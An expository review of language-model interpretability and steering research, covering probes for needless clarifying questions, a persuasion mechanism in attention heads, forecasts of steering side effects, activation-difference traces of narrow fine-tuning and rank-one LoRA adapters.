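In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) show how misleading an accurate probe can be. They studied models that ask needless questions. For example, a model told to ship the draft addressed to Sam asks which draft, although there is only one. They trained one probe to predict whether the model would ask, and another to detect whether the request was ambiguous.

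In four of the five model families studied, the second probe showed that the model had recognised the request as clear even when it went on to ask a needless question. Shifting this signal to make requests look even clearer stopped at most 1 of 74 needless questions in Qwen2.5 3B and none of 76 in Gemma 2 2B. The information was easy to read but had almost no effect on the decision. A developer who relied on the probe might have tried to improve the model's recognition of ambiguity, which wasn't the problem.

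Moving the activation along the first probe's direction affected whether the model asked or acted. Both changes were made at the last token of the prompt. The mild change set the activation's position along this direction to the average for cases where the model acts. The strong change moved it past that average by the distance between the asking and acting averages. If the averages were 2 for asking and −1 for acting, the mild change would set the position to −1 and the strong one to −4. The table shows how many needless questions each change turned into actions. The last two columns are for LoRA adapters trained on corrected replies, either only in layers around the effective one or in all layers. A run passed if it cut needless questions enough without losing many justified ones or much general ability.

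| Model | Mild change | Strong change | Adapter in selected layers, runs passed | Adapter in all layers, runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 20% | 97% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 83% | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 20% | 72% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 16% | 95% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 75% | 100% | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Random directions had almost no effect, but Zavattari and colleagues tested them only with the mild change. Asking and acting hardly differ along a random direction, so this control barely moved the activation. In a more informative control on Gemma, they took a direction from the difference between instructions to always ask and never ask. With the mild change, this direction stopped all 76 needless questions, while the probe's direction stopped only nine, so the probe's direction worked but was not the most effective one.

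Even causal evidence about the right layer didn't show where to train. Confining the adapter to that part of the model worked reliably only on Qwen, and on Gemma the resulting model never asked any questions. Zavattari and colleagues wrote down two rules to predict when confinement would help, but both failed on new models.

A fuller explanation must trace the fault from the prompt to the answer. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) did this for models that answer a multiple-choice question correctly but change their answer after reading a persuasive passage. They replaced one component's output at a time with its output from the run without persuasion, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered. Only a few attention heads in the middle layers had a large effect. These heads copy whichever answer option they attend to, and a single direction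 in the options' activations largely controls which one that is. Earlier heads pick up keywords from the passage and shift the activations along this direction.

Sun and colleagues found the same mechanism in four model families and used it to develop a small weight change that makes the heads less sensitive to persuasion. A good explanation can therefore guide a weight change as well as steering. Nobody has identified a similar mechanism for the paraphrase failures in the Llama 2 study.

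### Predicting side effects

A developer who can't explain an intervention may still be able to predict its side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects 66 others, including conciseness and refusal, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each steering vector, they generated replies to 96 prompts at five steering strengths, four times each. A language model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4. The size of each side effect was the slope of the scores against steering strength.

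Between 33 and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Many of these side effects followed a common pattern in which replies became more elaborate or more terse. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards taking the initiative affected 36 other behaviours.

A common check uses cosine similarity to compare the directions of two steering vectors, assuming that similar vectors have similar effects. Across the three models, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best adjusted version explained 23%. When only significant side effects were tested, one version explained 35% on Gemma 3 12B but only 5% on Qwen. A developer would need to measure the side effects first to know which version to trust.

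A more basic limitation is that similarity is the same in both directions, while side effects can differ depending on which of two traits is steered. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

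Ong and colleagues therefore developed a forecast that treats the steered behaviour and the affected one differently. It needs only ordinary, unsteered replies, from which they learn two things. A linear map W predicts the activation four or five layers after the steered layer, and for each behaviour j a linear probe r_j predicts its score from that later activation. The forecast effect of steering vector v_i on behaviour j is

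r_j · (W v_i).

Suppose v_i is (1, 0), W turns it into (0.6, 0.8), and r_j is (0.5, −1). The forecast is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so steering should weaken the behaviour. Without W, the product would be +0.5, and we would expect steering to strengthen the behaviour.

The next table shows how well different methods ranked the side effects of a vector that was new to them. A score of 1 would mean a perfect ranking.

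| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Adjusted cosine similarity | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar measured vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast clearly beats similarity but is still far from the limit. These scores cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. On all 67 behaviours, the forecast scored between 0.22 and 0.30.

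For the tenth of pairs with the largest forecasts, the forecast correctly predicted whether the behaviour would become stronger or weaker 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Cosine similarity was right 66 to 75% of the time on the pairs it ranked highest, and a matched comparison found no clear difference between the two methods. A simple average of how strongly each behaviour had reacted to other vectors was better than the forecast at finding the largest side effects. The paper's conclusion that side effects are "largely predictable" is therefore too strong.

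How much effort the forecast saves also depends on how many vectors a developer has. Measuring one vector's side effects directly took 1,920 steered replies, while the forecast needed 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered ones. For a single vector, direct measurement makes more sense. The forecast becomes useful when there are dozens of candidates, because the same unsteered replies can be reused for all of them.

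### Examining a fine-tuned model

The effects of fine-tuning can also be partly read from a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice, with their originals. They ran each pair of models on 10,000 unrelated texts and, for each of the first five tokens, averaged the difference in activations over the texts. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as a steering vector made it write text much like its training data.

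A language model agent that had these clues and could send five test prompts to each pair of models identified the general aim of the training for 30 of the 33 models. The best agent without the clues did so for only 39% of the models, even with 50 prompts.

The method works partly because narrow training overfits. When Minder and colleagues mixed in one unrelated text for every ten training examples, the traces became much weaker, and when they mixed in one for every example, the agents failed. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Fine-tuning on 500 film reviews might well be narrow enough to leave one, but a trace about film reviews wouldn't show whether the model had become more consistent.

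Small adapters are easier to study. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-one adapter for Qwen2.5 32B on 1,000 reasoning examples. The adapter had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model but achieved 73 to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning on three tests. Researchers can follow everything the adapter responds to at each token through 448 numbers.

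Interpreting those numbers is harder. A language model judged that 22% of them had a clear single meaning, about the same as for ordinary neurons. A sparse autoencoder trained on all 448 produced features, 62% of which had a clear single meaning. When Ward and colleagues steered with the adapter's directions, the results were inconclusive, and visible effects required more than 50 times the normal activation. Like the hand-written labels in LF-Steering, these labels describe what a component responds to, which may differ from what it does.

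Above rank one, an adapter's internal numbers don't even have a fixed meaning. As *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) points out, for any invertible matrix M,

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA).

The two versions make the same total change, BA, to the model but produce different intermediate numbers. One can study BA, but labelling the intermediate numbers is arbitrary without some further constraint.

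### Where steering is more transparent

Steering is clearly better than full fine-tuning if a developer needs to see, confine or switch off a change. Its advantage over a small adapter is smaller, because developers can confine and remove adapters too. A constant steering vector is simpler than an adapter mainly because it adds the same thing for every prompt, whereas an adapter's effect depends on the input.

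Steering has no inherent advantage for explaining a fault. Intervening on the heads in the Llama 2 edit had some effect, but calling them the cause of inconsistency would require experiments like those of Sun and colleagues. Steering may have a small advantage for predicting side effects, because a developer knows the vector before using it and can make a rough forecast. Ong and colleagues didn't test forecasts for fine-tuning. For either method, running the changed model on a wide range of prompts is still more dependable than a forecast.
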